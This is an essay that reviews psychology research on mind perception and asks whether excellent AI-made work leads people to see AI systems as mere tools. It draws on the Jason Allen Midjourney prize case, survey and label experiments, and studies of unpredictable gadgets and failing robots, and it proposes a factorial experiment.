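# When high-quality AI output makes people see the system as a mere tool

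## The claim and the terms it uses

When people look at a picture, report or computer program made by an artificial intelligence (AI) system, they judge the work, and they often form some idea of the system too. Psychologists call that second judgement mind perception, which means attributing mental capacities to something, whether or not it has them. The claim is that excellent work can lead people to see the system as a mere tool and to credit the person who typed the instructions or the company that built it. This is less obvious than the opposite view, that a system seems more like a mind as its work gets better. If the claim is true, seeing the system as a tool should also affect whom people blame when an AI system does harm, how much they fear such systems and what rules they want for them.

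### One picture, two reactions

In 2022 Jason Allen, the owner of a games company in Colorado, won first prize in the digital art category at the state fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He had made the picture with Midjourney, a program that turns written instructions into images. Roose (2022), in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren’t Happy*, quotes Allen as saying that his early experiments with the program felt "like some otherworldly force was involved" and, of the result, "A.I. won. Humans lost." In the same article Allen says the ethics lie with people, not the technology. Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition*, from about the same time, reports that he called AI "a tool like a paintbrush". One of the fair's two judges agreed and compared it to Photoshop.

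So Allen expressed both views, "the machine is creative" and "the machine is a good brush", about the same picture within days. The case shows little more than that, because Allen had reasons to prefer the brush view. He could claim the prize only if the picture was his, and he had worked on it at length. He started from a short idea (a Victorian-style woman in a frilly dress and a space helmet) but reported more than 80 hours of adjustment and some 900 images. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit Allen later brought over the picture, repeats his count of at least 624 prompts. The case therefore doesn't show whether Midjourney looked like a brush because of the quality of the picture or the labour behind it.

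Output quality means how good people judge a piece of work to be, regardless of who made it or how. The fair's judges accidentally came close to assessing quality alone. Allen had entered the picture as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", but according to the fair's spokeswoman the judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program. The entry was formally a case of disclosed authorship, where the audience learns that AI made the work, but in effect it was hidden authorship, where the audience has to guess.

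Perceived agency is how much people think a system can plan, choose, control itself and pursue goals. Perceived experience is how much they think it can feel, for example pain or pleasure. Both terms refer to observers' beliefs and leave open what the system can really do, which philosophers disagree about. Someone who holds the tool view sees a system as an instrument that carries out other people's purposes and has no goals of its own. That implies low perceived agency, but people also see almost no agency in things they don't consider tools, such as rocks.

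The tool view is common even when people aren't looking at something AI made. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and collected nearly 12,000 metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024. "Tool" was among the 20 dominant metaphors. An observer who calls Midjourney a brush may therefore have held that view before seeing the picture, and the picture may not have influenced it.

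### Two dimensions of mind

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested researchers' general assumption that things differ only in how much mind they seem to have. Their online survey used 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dog, an adult man, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each respondent picked one mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, and judged which character had more of it in each of the 78 pairs. The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to compute every character's average on each of 18 capacities. They then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which capacities rise and fall together.

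The capacities fell into two groups. Experience consisted of hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. Agency consisted of self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience, a combination that a single scale of "more or less mind" cannot represent.

The two dimensions also went with different moral judgements, agency with responsibility and experience with protection. Across the characters, ratings of how much one deserved punishment for causing a death correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Ratings of how painful it would be to harm the character correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. A claim about tools and blame is therefore mainly a claim about agency.

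Measures of perceived agency depend heavily on which capacities a researcher asks about. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) gives each capacity's loadings on agency and experience, which show roughly how strongly it belongs to each factor. Self-control loads almost entirely on agency (0.97, against 0.18 for experience), while thought (0.73 and 0.68) and communication (0.74 and 0.66) load almost equally on both. A study that measures a chatbot's agency by asking whether it communicates is therefore using an item that separates the two factors poorly, and on which any system that produces fluent text has an advantage.

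Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, kept planning and self-control as measures of agency. Their first agency question is "To what extent can this entity make plans and work towards goals?", and the second is the same question about exercising self-control. The two experience questions are about physical or emotional pain and physical or emotional pleasure. Answers run from 0 to 100. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, put the same four questions to mock jurors about the generative AI systems they use every day.

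In the study by Ladak and colleagues, 975 Americans each rated 13 entities from a pool of 26 that included 14 AI systems. The AI systems' agency ratings ranged from 21.85 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, to 39.42 for Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4.01 and an adult human 93.72. The chatbots (ChatGPT, the companion app Replika and the mental health app Wysa) were in the middle of the AI range, below Tesla's self-driving car. Ratings of robots varied, with the humanoid Sophia near the top of the AI range and the Roomba vacuum cleaner towards the bottom with Jennie. At most, an AI system's rating was statistically indistinguishable from those of some of the least agentic living things in the pool, such as a chicken.

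Ratings of experience were lower and varied less, from 4.86 for the Roomba to 16.87 for Jennie, and the ratings for ChatGPT did not differ significantly from those for a rock. This is consistent with the point in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, that crediting a system with competence or agency does not commit anyone to thinking that it feels.

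More recent ratings also put agency above experience. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, asked people at fairs, shopping venues and a museum about AI in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, the mean rating was 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. The agency figure is just above the midpoint, while every AI system in the earlier study fell below it. That difference isn't good evidence of a rise, because the questions, the sample and what people were rating all changed.

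None of these numbers measures the effect of output quality. Participants in the 2025 study saw a name, a picture and two sentences of description for each system, but none of its work. The two systems rated highest on agency, Cicero and the board game program AlphaZero, were the only two whose descriptions compared them with the best human players. This seems to count against the idea that high-quality output makes people see a system as a mere tool. The image generator DALL-E scored well below them, although its description praised its "highly detailed and unique visuals". That description also mentioned "user-provided prompts", while the game players' descriptions mentioned no user. Perhaps a visible prompter (the person who instructs the system) matters more than the quality of the work, but this is a guess, because the study did not vary either one.

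### What perceived agency is not

Several neighbouring judgements are easy to confuse with perceived agency, and a study of one of them is weak evidence about the other.

The stock example of intelligence is a chess engine, which plays brilliantly but has no desires. Participants' ratings only partly support this. AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, ranked second among the AI systems on agency, but participants still rated it below an ant for planning and self-control, even though they had just read that it beats the best human players. Ladak and colleagues did not ask about intelligence, but it is hard to believe that anyone thought the ant was more intelligent.

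*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) separates intelligence from agency more clearly. People who called chatbots socially intelligent mostly pointed to visible behaviour, such as recognising an emotion and responding to it, and did not assume intent or agency. The field also uses these terms inconsistently. One paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "Intelligence" for a dimension that includes reasoning and planning, which is close to what others call agency. The wording of a study's questions is therefore a better guide to what it measured than the label.

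DALL-E illustrates how creativity and perceived agency can differ. Participants read that it produces unique images, but rated it lower in agency than Spot, a four-legged robot for industrial inspections. This is only an illustration, because the study again has no creativity score to compare with the agency score.

The example for humanlikeness is firmer. The description of Replika mentioned a virtual human-like body, emotional support and empathic conversation, yet people attributed less agency to it than to a car. The difference between humanlikeness and agency matters when interpreting trends. Cheng and colleagues found that the humanlikeness of Americans' metaphors for AI rose by 34% over their study period. They measured it by how readily a language model would replace "AI" in the metaphor with "he" or "she" instead of "it". A metaphor like "AI is a teacher" scores high on that measure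 even if the person who wrote it doesn't think AI has plans.

People who distrust AI may even see more agency in it than people who are happy to rely on it. In the same study, "thief" was one of the metaphors that best predicted attitudes, and it predicted lower trust and less willingness to use AI. A thief has aims and makes plans, so the metaphor implies agency.

Ladak and colleagues measured responsibility separately, by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Cicero ranked first on agency, but on responsibility it scored above only the Roomba and AlphaZero. The self-driving car came first with 54.58, level with a chimpanzee. The researchers suggest that the severity of possible harm may explain the gap, because a car, unlike a program that plays Diplomacy, can kill someone.

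### A chain of four steps

With the terms apart, the claim can be set out as a sequence:

1. Good output sets people looking for its source.
2. They find the source in a person, either the prompter or someone at the developer (the organisation that built the system). Credit moves from the system to people, which is a credit shift.
3. Having placed the planning and choosing in that person, they see less of it in the system. Perceived agency falls and the tool view gains.
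4. Their views on responsibility, their fear of the system and their demand for regulation change accordingly.

Each step can fail while the others hold, which is a reason not to treat evidence for one step as evidence for the whole claim. For example, if each step held in 70% of cases (an invented figure), independently of the others, all of them would hold in only about one case in four.

The first step may fail because people don't look for the cause of a success. In *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, Waytz, Gray and colleagues review research in which people search for causes more after bad events than after good ones. Someone who asks for a picture and gets a good one may just use it. They could still hold the tool view, but they would have reached it without any credit shift.

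At the second step, the search for a source may end somewhere else. Allen took the prompter to be the source. Jessica Hair, who took third place in the same category, asked in a local news report reposted on downes.ca whether the program's creator should share the credit. *The AI Artist Paradox* (Heydon, 2026) goes further and argues that if the generator is only a tool, the artist is whoever made the generator. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts neither answer. It argues in its brief that Allen supplied ideas, Midjourney turned them into an image, and most of what the image expresses comes from the program's training data and random noise. On that account, the source is not a person or any other kind of mind.

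The whole claim depends on the third step, which assumes that credit is a fixed sum, but people can give one party more credit without giving another less. The same brief compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives directions and rejects several attempts. Someone can admire the collector's taste and still think the painter had a plan. A fall in perceived agency would also be harder to observe than a rise, because every AI system in the 2025 ratings already scored below 40 out of 100.

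Even a real fall might change little. The strong link between agency and punishment in the 2007 survey held across characters as different as a frog and God. Among AI systems alone, Ladak and colleagues found that ten extra points of perceived agency went with fewer than three extra points on the responsibility scale, and that agency and experience together accounted for 11% of the variation. Fear and the demand for regulation are even less closely tied to perceived agency, because a person can fear a tool because of who controls it. Allen insisted that the technology was blameless, but told Roose that artists should direct their anger at companies that replace them with AI tools. Someone who takes that advice sees AI as a tool and may want regulation as much as before, but aimed at the companies.

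## Does better output raise or lower perceived agency?

To test the third step directly, researchers would have to tell people that AI made a piece of work, show some of them better work than others, and ask everyone how much agency the system has. Few experiments come close, and none of those found that better work reliably lowers perceived agency. In the closest one, better work raised perceived agency with one kind of text and made no reliable difference with another.

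### Experiments that varied the work

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, asked 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, to judge a translation program called TransLingo. Participants believed they were testing a working prototype, but the researchers had prepared all the translations beforehand. The program appeared to translate an English passage into Chinese and back, so participants could compare the final English with the original.

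Some participants read simple stories generated with ChatGPT, and others read passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. The output was either an easy paraphrase by ChatGPT that left out some of the content, or the same paraphrase revised by a researcher to restore much of what was missing. The revised version was more faithful to the original, but it was unclear whether people would think it better.

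With the simple stories, people noticed that the faithful version was better, rating its quality 5.85 out of 7 and the paraphrase 5.27. They also gave the system a higher agency score for the faithful version, 6.82 against 5.77 on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of about half a standard deviation. With the *Meditations*, they rated the quality of the two versions almost identically (5.23 and 5.21). The agency score was half a point lower for the faithful version, but the margin of error included zero. So people saw more agency in the system when they noticed better work, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

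The main weakness of this comparison is that the researchers collected ratings of the paraphrases and the faithful versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, when people were quickly getting used to AI. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned to a version. But if people in one period had simply thought more highly of AI, the agency score should have been higher for both kinds of text, and it was higher only for the simple stories. A difference between the periods could still explain the result if it affected only the readers of simple stories, which seems less likely.

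The agency score is a bigger problem for using this result against the tool view, because someone could give TransLingo full marks on it and still regard the system as an excellent tool. The score averages answers to four questions about how smart the system seems, how well it understands the context, how well it could anticipate what is about to be written, and how well it can "plan and choose the best translation options available". Only the last resembles the planning question that Ladak and colleagues used, and none is about self-control or having goals.

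*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) avoided the timing problem by showing every participant every level of quality. In the relevant part of the experiment, 58 people talked to a chatbot they knew was AI. The researchers instructed it to show minimal, medium or maximal competence and, independently, one of three levels of warmth. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised usefulness ratings by about 3 points on a seven-point scale and trust by 2.3, but had no significant effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Warmth raised the humanlike rating by 1.3 points.

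Humanlikeness is different from agency, and none of the ten questions was about planning or self-control. One question, about whether the AI could take the user's perspective or understand their intent, comes closer to agency, and maximal competence raised that rating by about one point. The increase may be partly a halo effect, in which one good impression raises unrelated ratings, because the more competent chatbot also seemed warmer. The instructions also associated competence with confidence, so participants may have responded to the chatbot's manner as well as the quality of its answers. Still, none of these ratings suggests that a more competent chatbot seems less like a mind.

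### Weaker evidence for a rise

Mao and colleagues also examined how participants' ratings were related, using a structural equation model, which estimates several assumed relationships at once. Perceived quality was positively associated with perceived intelligence (β = .770), which was positively associated with agency attribution (β = .650). The coefficients are in standard deviations, so a person who rated quality one standard deviation higher would be expected to rate intelligence 0.77 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect association of about 0.50 between quality and agency through perceived intelligence.

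Participants gave all these ratings in one questionnaire after seeing the translations, so the ratings can't establish that good translations make a system look intelligent, or that looking intelligent makes it look like an agent. Several other explanations would produce the same numbers. People who already believed that AI has something like a mind may have judged the translations more generously, which would reverse the direction of influence. Others may have given high ratings on every scale. These explanations can't be distinguished statistically. In a simple chain of three ratings, the predicted correlation between the first and the last is the product of the other two correlations, whichever direction the influence runs.

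The questions on the two scales also overlap. The intelligence scale includes the statement that TransLingo "can understand the input text accurately", while the agency scale has questions about how well it understands the context of the text and how smart it seems. Some of the .650 probably comes from people answering similar questions in similar ways. Mao and colleagues treat the coefficients as associations, not effects.

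Experiments that deliberately vary performance avoid the problem of causal direction, but they tend to measure perceived intelligence rather than agency. Mao and colleagues cite one by Zieger and colleagues in which people considered highly reliable in-car assistants more intelligent than unreliable ones. The ratings of AlphaZero showed that a system can perform brilliantly without seeming to have much agency.

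Other studies looked at the effect of seeing any of a system's work, whatever its quality. In a review of earlier research, Ladak and colleagues report that ratings of ChatGPT's agency and experience rose after people saw its responses to three prompts. A Psychology Today column about research by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) suggests that familiarity may make chatbots seem "less like tools and more like social actors". These findings run opposite to the claim that high-quality output makes people see a system as a mere tool, but they concern exposure, not quality. Without a group that saw worse answers, we can't tell whether good answers raised the ratings or whether any answers would have.

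Descriptions of a system can have a similar effect. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In two of them, people rated an AI comparable to current models, then considered it more moral after reading that a breakthrough had rapidly made it more intelligent. Across the studies, people inferred moral motivation as well as moral competence from intelligence. This is some evidence against the claim that better output makes an AI seem like a mere tool, because a mere tool has no motives. However, these participants were told that the system was intelligent. Someone looking at a fine picture has to infer this, and may instead credit the prompter's taste.

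### Why changing the label is different

Much of the research on AI art changes only who is credited with the work. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, expected that seeing AI art would make people see more mind in AI. They divided 470 Americans into three groups. One group saw Midjourney art introduced as the work of AI, another saw the same art credited to a fictional human artist, and the third saw no art. All three then rated the agency of AI in general from 1 to 7.

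The averages were 2.70 after art labelled as AI-made, 2.89 after art labelled as human-made and 2.77 after no art. The average for art labelled as AI-made was the lowest, as expected if the claim is true, but it did not differ significantly from either of the others, and the 0.07 difference from no art could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.29 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller effect in either direction.

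In the group that saw art labelled as AI-made, Malecki and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how much people appreciated the picture and how much agency they saw in AI (r = .05). People who appreciated the picture more were, however, much more willing to accept AI as an artist (r = .49). The group had only 157 people, so the true correlation with agency could be weakly negative or positive. As with the translation coefficients, people gave both ratings in one sitting, so even a strong correlation would not have shown causation.

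This correlation is close to zero, even though the corresponding association in the translation study is about 0.50. Differences in the questions may explain much of the gap. TransLingo's users rated how well a particular system could do the task they had just watched it do. The art viewers rated "AI" in general, on items such as whether it has the capacity to exercise self-control. If so, good work may convince people that a system is skilled without changing their view of whether it governs itself. Another explanation, from Malecki and colleagues, is that a single picture is too little to change a general belief about AI.

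They also suggest that viewers may accept AI as an artist only in a limited sense and treat it as a useful artistic instrument. This is close to the tool view, but they offer it as a possible explanation for a result about perceived threat and did not measure it. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction*, Zhou (2025) interviewed 21 design students about a picture generated by ChatGPT and told them partway through that AI had made it. One student said of AI, "It just does what we tell it to do." That student gave one of the two lowest ratings for humanlikeness and believed that only humans can make art. The student's view of AI as a tool seems to have come from this belief rather than from admiration for the picture.

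Labels have a clearer effect when people rate the supposed maker instead of AI in general. *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2023) describes two experiments in which 176 people in Germany and 381 in the United States saw abstract pictures generated by AI. Some were told that an AI had made the picture, and others that a human artist had. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI artist's agency at 2.74 on a five-point scale and the human artist's at 3.22, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. In the second, the ratings were 2.54 and 3.85, a difference of 1.43 standard deviations.

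These are substantial gaps, but they don't show what happens when AI's work gets better, because a label experiment changes what people believe about a picture's maker while keeping the picture the same. Testing the effect of quality requires changing the picture while keeping the maker the same. Suppose the AI artist's average of 2.54 combined 2.24 for the weaker pictures and 2.84 for the stronger ones, so that perceived agency rose with quality. If the two figures were swapped, perceived agency would fall with quality, but the average would still be 2.54 and the gap to the human artist would still be 1.31.

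Participants were also lukewarm about the pictures, which were small abstract images. Their appreciation averaged about 2.5 out of 7 in both experiments, regardless of who they thought had made the pictures. Their responses are therefore unlikely to show how excellent work affects perceived agency.

Labels can also change how good the work seems. In the 2025 experiment, appreciation of the same pictures was 4.32 when the label named AI and 4.93 when it named a human. The two groups therefore differ both in who they think made the pictures and in how good they think the pictures are.

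Researchers can avoid this by varying the work and the label separately. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) did so with relationship advice. Participants read advice written by either a human or an AI, under a label that could be true or false. They rated the AI's advice higher for quality and for cognitive empathy (understanding another person's state of mind), whatever the label. About 31% of participants failed a check on what they had been told, so the label may have been too easy to miss. The experiment also compared human writing with AI writing, which can differ in many ways besides quality, and it did not measure agency. But it shows that researchers can separate people's reactions to the content of a work from their reactions to its supposed author.

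### How opposite effects can cancel

Even an experiment that varied quality properly could miss a credit shift, because better work might both raise and lower perceived agency. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that replacing a mediocre picture with an excellent one raises the system's perceived competence by 0.6 points, and that each point of perceived competence adds 0.5 points of perceived agency. That would raise perceived agency by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 points.

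Suppose the excellent picture also raises the credit people give to the humans involved by 0.5 points, and each point of human credit lowers perceived agency by 0.4 points. The added human credit would then lower perceived agency by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 points, leaving a net rise of 0.10. A researcher who measured only agency might take this rise as evidence against the claim, even though people did shift credit to humans and that shift did reduce the agency they saw in the system.

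The researcher would more likely detect no difference. An experiment needs roughly 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 if agency ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, as they did in the study by Malecki and colleagues.

The direction of the net effect could also depend on the situation. If human credit rose by 0.9 instead of 0.5, perhaps because the audience knew that the prompter had worked on the picture for weeks, the second effect would be −0.36 and perceived agency would fall by 0.06 overall. With the other numbers unchanged, the net effect turns negative once human credit rises by more than 0.75. Better work could therefore make Midjourney seem more like a tool when Jason Allen uses it, but more like an artist when the user has typed only a single sentence.

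Messingschlager and Appel found that an AI label had opposing effects, though the outcome was how much people appreciated the picture, not how much agency they saw. In their second experiment, the label reduced the artist's perceived agency, and people who saw less agency in the artist appreciated the picture less. They estimated that this lowered appreciation by 0.70 points. The rest of the label's effect raised appreciation by 0.57 points, so the total effect was −0.13 points, which was not statistically significant.

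Messingschlager and Appel suspected that the positive effect (+0.57) arose because people expected little from an AI artist and were pleasantly surprised. But the pictures measured up to people's expectations equally under both labels, so surprise could not explain it. The split between −0.70 and +0.57 also depends on the assumption that perceived agency influences appreciation. If liking a picture makes people see more agency in its maker, part of the −0.70 reflects that reverse influence instead.

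The two effects may cancel out, so the lack of a fall in perceived agency does not necessarily refute the claim. But this possibility is not evidence for the claim, because anyone could explain away a rise in perceived agency by saying that credit also shifted to the human, only too weakly to offset the rise. Researchers can test that explanation only if they also measure how much credit people give the human.

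### An experiment that could settle the question

Malecki and colleagues call for experiments that vary the quality of art attributed to AI and to humans. Testing the claim also requires varying how much a human contributed. In the simplest design, participants are randomly assigned to one of four combinations, in which they see work of high or low quality and are told that the prompter contributed either a little or a lot. Everyone is told that an AI system made the work from a person's instructions.

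All the pictures should come from the same system. A separate group of people who don't know the pictures' source would first rate a large number of them, and the researchers would choose from the highest and lowest rated. The weaker pictures should be dull rather than visibly broken, because studies of robot errors suggest that mistakes can make a machine seem to have a mind. The study should also use many pictures at each quality level. Mao and colleagues used two texts of each kind, so it is hard to know whether their result would hold for other texts.

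The researchers would vary human input by attaching one of two accounts to the same picture. In one, the prompter typed a sentence and accepted the first result. In the other, the prompter wrote hundreds of prompts over several weeks, much as Allen did. This should change how much credit the prompter receives. If people who read the second account saw less agency in the system, neither the quality of the work nor their general opinion of AI could explain the difference. The result would still be ambiguous, because an account of heavy human involvement also implies that the system decided little for itself.

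Agency questions should cover planning, self-control and having goals of one's own, with intelligence and competence measured separately. Participants should rate the credit due to the system, the prompter and the developer on three independent scales. If they divided 100 points among the three instead, more credit for one would have to mean less for another, which is the assumption the experiment is supposed to test. Half the participants should answer the agency questions first and half the credit questions first, in case thinking about one affects the other.

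The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Perceived agency when quality is high rather than low | Credit when quality is high rather than low |
|---|---|---|
| Good work makes the system seem more like an agent | Rises, whatever the human input | System gains clearly |
| Credit shifts to the prompter | Falls, mainly when human input is large | Prompter gains most |
| Credit shifts to the developer | Falls even when human input is small | Developer gains most |
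| Opposite effects cancel | Changes little | People gain, while the system's perceived competence also rises |

If perceived agency fell but nobody's credit changed, the cause would have to be something other than a shift in credit, such as the system seeming more predictable. If human credit and perceived agency rose together, the third step would fail even though the second held.

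## Why failure and surprise suggest a mind and smooth success may not

People might also come to see the system as a tool without any shift in credit, if they think about minds mainly when something puzzles them or goes wrong. A system that works well would then give them no reason to consider whether it has a mind.

The evidence comes from experiments with gadgets, robots and a mechanical claw, and nearly all of these experiments predate today's chatbots. The researchers varied how predictable a device was, or whether and how it went wrong, but none compared good work with better work.

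### The wish to predict and control

Effectance motivation is the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) named it as one of three causes of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to nonhuman things. The other two are the desire for social contact and how readily people apply what they know about humans. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) links effectance motivation to attributing agency and the desire for social contact to attributing experience, though in judgements about groups of people.

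Cars are the usual example. Waytz and colleagues write in their review that a car that responds predictably to its driver seems mindless, while one that lurches forward during braking may seem to have a mind of its own. In an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Nicholas Epley says that when a car won't start, "then you give it a mind."

Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, suggests that attributing intentions to something helps people see a pattern in scattered events, and that knowing what it wants helps them predict what it will do next, which is the idea behind the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". People also know more about humans than about almost anything else, so they reason from the human case when they know little about something. Harris (2020) adds that people who attribute a fault to a machine's mind can feel in control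 of the machine again.

Attributing a mind to something does seem to make people feel better able to understand and predict it. In one experiment that Waytz describes, participants watched short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively, and felt better able to understand and predict the two they had humanised. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* points out that the relationship may therefore run both ways. This complicates the idea that predictable behaviour makes a system look like a tool, because the behaviour may seem predictable because people have already attributed a mind to the system. People can also find something predictable and still see a mind in it, as most of us do with close friends.

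Control matters as well as predictability. In a 2003 experiment by Barrett and Johnson, which Waytz also describes, participants who controlled an electromagnet that moved a set of marbles rarely spoke of the marbles as having intentions. Participants without control did so significantly more often. A prompter who gets exactly what they asked for is a little like the participants with the magnet, and someone who sees only the finished picture is more like those without it. If the result carries over, the prompter could see the picture as a tool's work while the audience sees it as an agent's, regardless of its quality.

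### Unpredictable gadgets

In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the theory on machines. In their first study, a survey, people attributed more mind to their computers the more often the computers malfunctioned. This correlation doesn't establish that malfunctions were the cause, because people who already think of their computer as moody may remember more of its faults.

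The experiments are better evidence. In three of them, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that worked unpredictably than to ones that worked predictably. In brain scans, unpredictable gadgets also produced more activity in regions that people use to think about other people's minds. In a further experiment, everyone watched videos of a robot, but the researchers paid only some participants to predict what it would do. The paid participants saw the robot as more humanlike. This is the most direct evidence for effectance motivation, because the payment changed how much people wanted to predict the robot.

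However, a predictable gadget may do the same poor job every time. *Do as I say* (Mubin and Bartneck, 2015) tried to separate predictability from success. Participants gave spoken commands to LEGO robots in a shooting game while a hidden experimenter worked the controls. For some participants, the robot obeyed every command. For others, it always turned the wrong way on one command, so it was faulty but predictable. In the unpredictable conditions, it went wrong on 30% of commands, chosen at random, and either corrected itself immediately or did not correct the mistake.

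The unpredictable robots seemed more humanlike, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Whether the robot ended up doing the right thing did not significantly affect how humanlike, or even how intelligent, it seemed. The researchers analysed data from only 23 participants, about six in each condition, so they could have missed all but very large effects. If the pattern held up in a bigger study, it would suggest that success doesn't make a machine seem less humanlike as long as it remains hard to predict.

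Their unpredictable robots still surprised people only by making mistakes. An experiment with dogs comes closer to surprise without failure, since a dog that wanders about unpredictably hasn't failed at anything. Participants watched a video of two dogs and rated the one that moved less predictably as more humanlike. But people already think dogs have minds, and they may not think that about software.

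### Bad outcomes

Failure may also suggest a mind for a reason other than surprise. Morewedge (2009), in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, found that people more readily infer an agent behind a bad event than behind an equally unexpected good one. Some participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. They more often believed their partner was a human, not a computer, when the offer was unusually mean than when it was unusually generous. This was true even when human partners had no money at stake.

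In later gambling experiments, people suspected more often after a loss than after a win that another person had influenced the result, although wins and losses were explicitly equally likely. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, this held whether people had expected to win or to lose. In the paper, Morewedge gives the everyday example of a computer user who thinks the machine is out to get them when an important file disappears, but doesn't credit any outside influence when a file turns up easily.

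These results should be applied to AI with care. Participants were judging whether an outside agent was involved, not how much agency a computer has. In the ultimatum game, a stingy offer made people less likely to think they were dealing with a computer. Participants were also judging their own gains and losses, and part of Morewedge's explanation is that people like to take credit for their successes. That part could apply to someone who prompts an AI for a picture, but not to someone who only sees the picture in a gallery.

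*Agency Attribution in Infancy* (Hamlin and Baron, 2014) is a useful check because infants are unlikely to be protecting their reputations. In the study, 40 six-month-olds watched a toy horse struggle to open a clear box with a toy inside. On the fifth attempt, a mechanical claw either helped the horse lift the lid or pushed the lid shut. The infants then saw the same claw repeatedly grasp one of two other toys, usually until they lost interest.

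The researchers then swapped the toys' positions. The claw now either reached along its old path for the new toy or took a new path to the old one. Infants generally look longer at what they don't expect, so if they looked longer when the claw reached for the new toy, that suggests they had seen the old toy as its goal. By this measure, they treated the claw that had shut the box as an agent, but not the claw that had opened it. In a control experiment, another claw replaced the horse, so the actions were similar but there was no animal to help or hinder. Hamlin and Baron concluded that the bad outcome, not the claw's movement, had caused the difference.

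The finding is less secure than it sounds. Each group had only 20 infants. Hamlin and Baron disclose that they started with 16 per group, found a significant effect in one group and a marginal difference between the groups, and then added four infants to each. Looking at the results before deciding whether to collect more data makes a false positive more likely.

The helpful claw is the closest thing in this research to a tool that works. But infants in earlier studies usually didn't treat a claw as an agent, so opening the box didn't change its apparent agency. Better AI work could lower perceived agency by removing failures only if weaker work had first raised it by noticeably going wrong. A dull picture isn't that kind of failure, so replacing it with a beautiful one wouldn't have this effect.

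### Robots that won't and robots that can't

Some failures suggest a mind much more than others. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) builds on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of how people judge each other. If a student fails a test despite trying hard, we blame a lack of ability, which the student can't control, but if the student went out partying instead of studying, we blame a lack of effort, which the student can control.

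The researchers showed 63 people seven videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at a task. In one, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half the participants saw it drop the giraffe on the way, as if it couldn't do the task. The others saw it grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away, as if it weren't trying.

Participants rated the robot's agency at 2.80 out of 5 when it seemed not to try and 2.12 when it seemed unable, a difference of over 0.9 standard deviations. The questions covered the robot's control over the situation and its ability to make its own decisions. This is a better measure of perceived agency than the one in the gadget experiments, which included consciousness and emotions as well as intentions and free will. Even so, agency and experience ratings were closely correlated in this study (r = .85), so people may have been reporting one general impression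 of a mind.

Throwing a giraffe is also more surprising than dropping it, and participants found the robots less predictable when they seemed not to be trying. When the researchers adjusted for predictability, the difference in agency became much smaller but remained significant (p = .038), while the difference in experience disappeared. As with the translation ratings, this can't establish what caused what. Van der Woerdt and Haselager suggest another possible explanation, that a robot that throws things away seems playful or stubborn. No participant saw a robot succeed, so we can't tell from this study whether a clumsy robot seems more or less like an agent than a competent one.

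Another experiment suggests that the same distinction matters when a robot breaks the rules. *To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2010 study by Short and colleagues in which people played rock–paper–scissors against a robot that sometimes cheated. People thought the robot had malfunctioned when it announced a different gesture from the one it had made, but they thought it was cheating on purpose when it changed its gesture.

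An image generator that draws a hand with six fingers fails roughly as the robot did when it dropped the giraffe. A chatbot that can clearly do a task but ignores half the request fails in a way more like the throw. If these comparisons are right, removing clumsy errors should do little to make a system look like a tool, while removing apparent disobedience could do a lot. But people would then be responding to obedience rather than quality, and an obedient system can still produce mediocre work.

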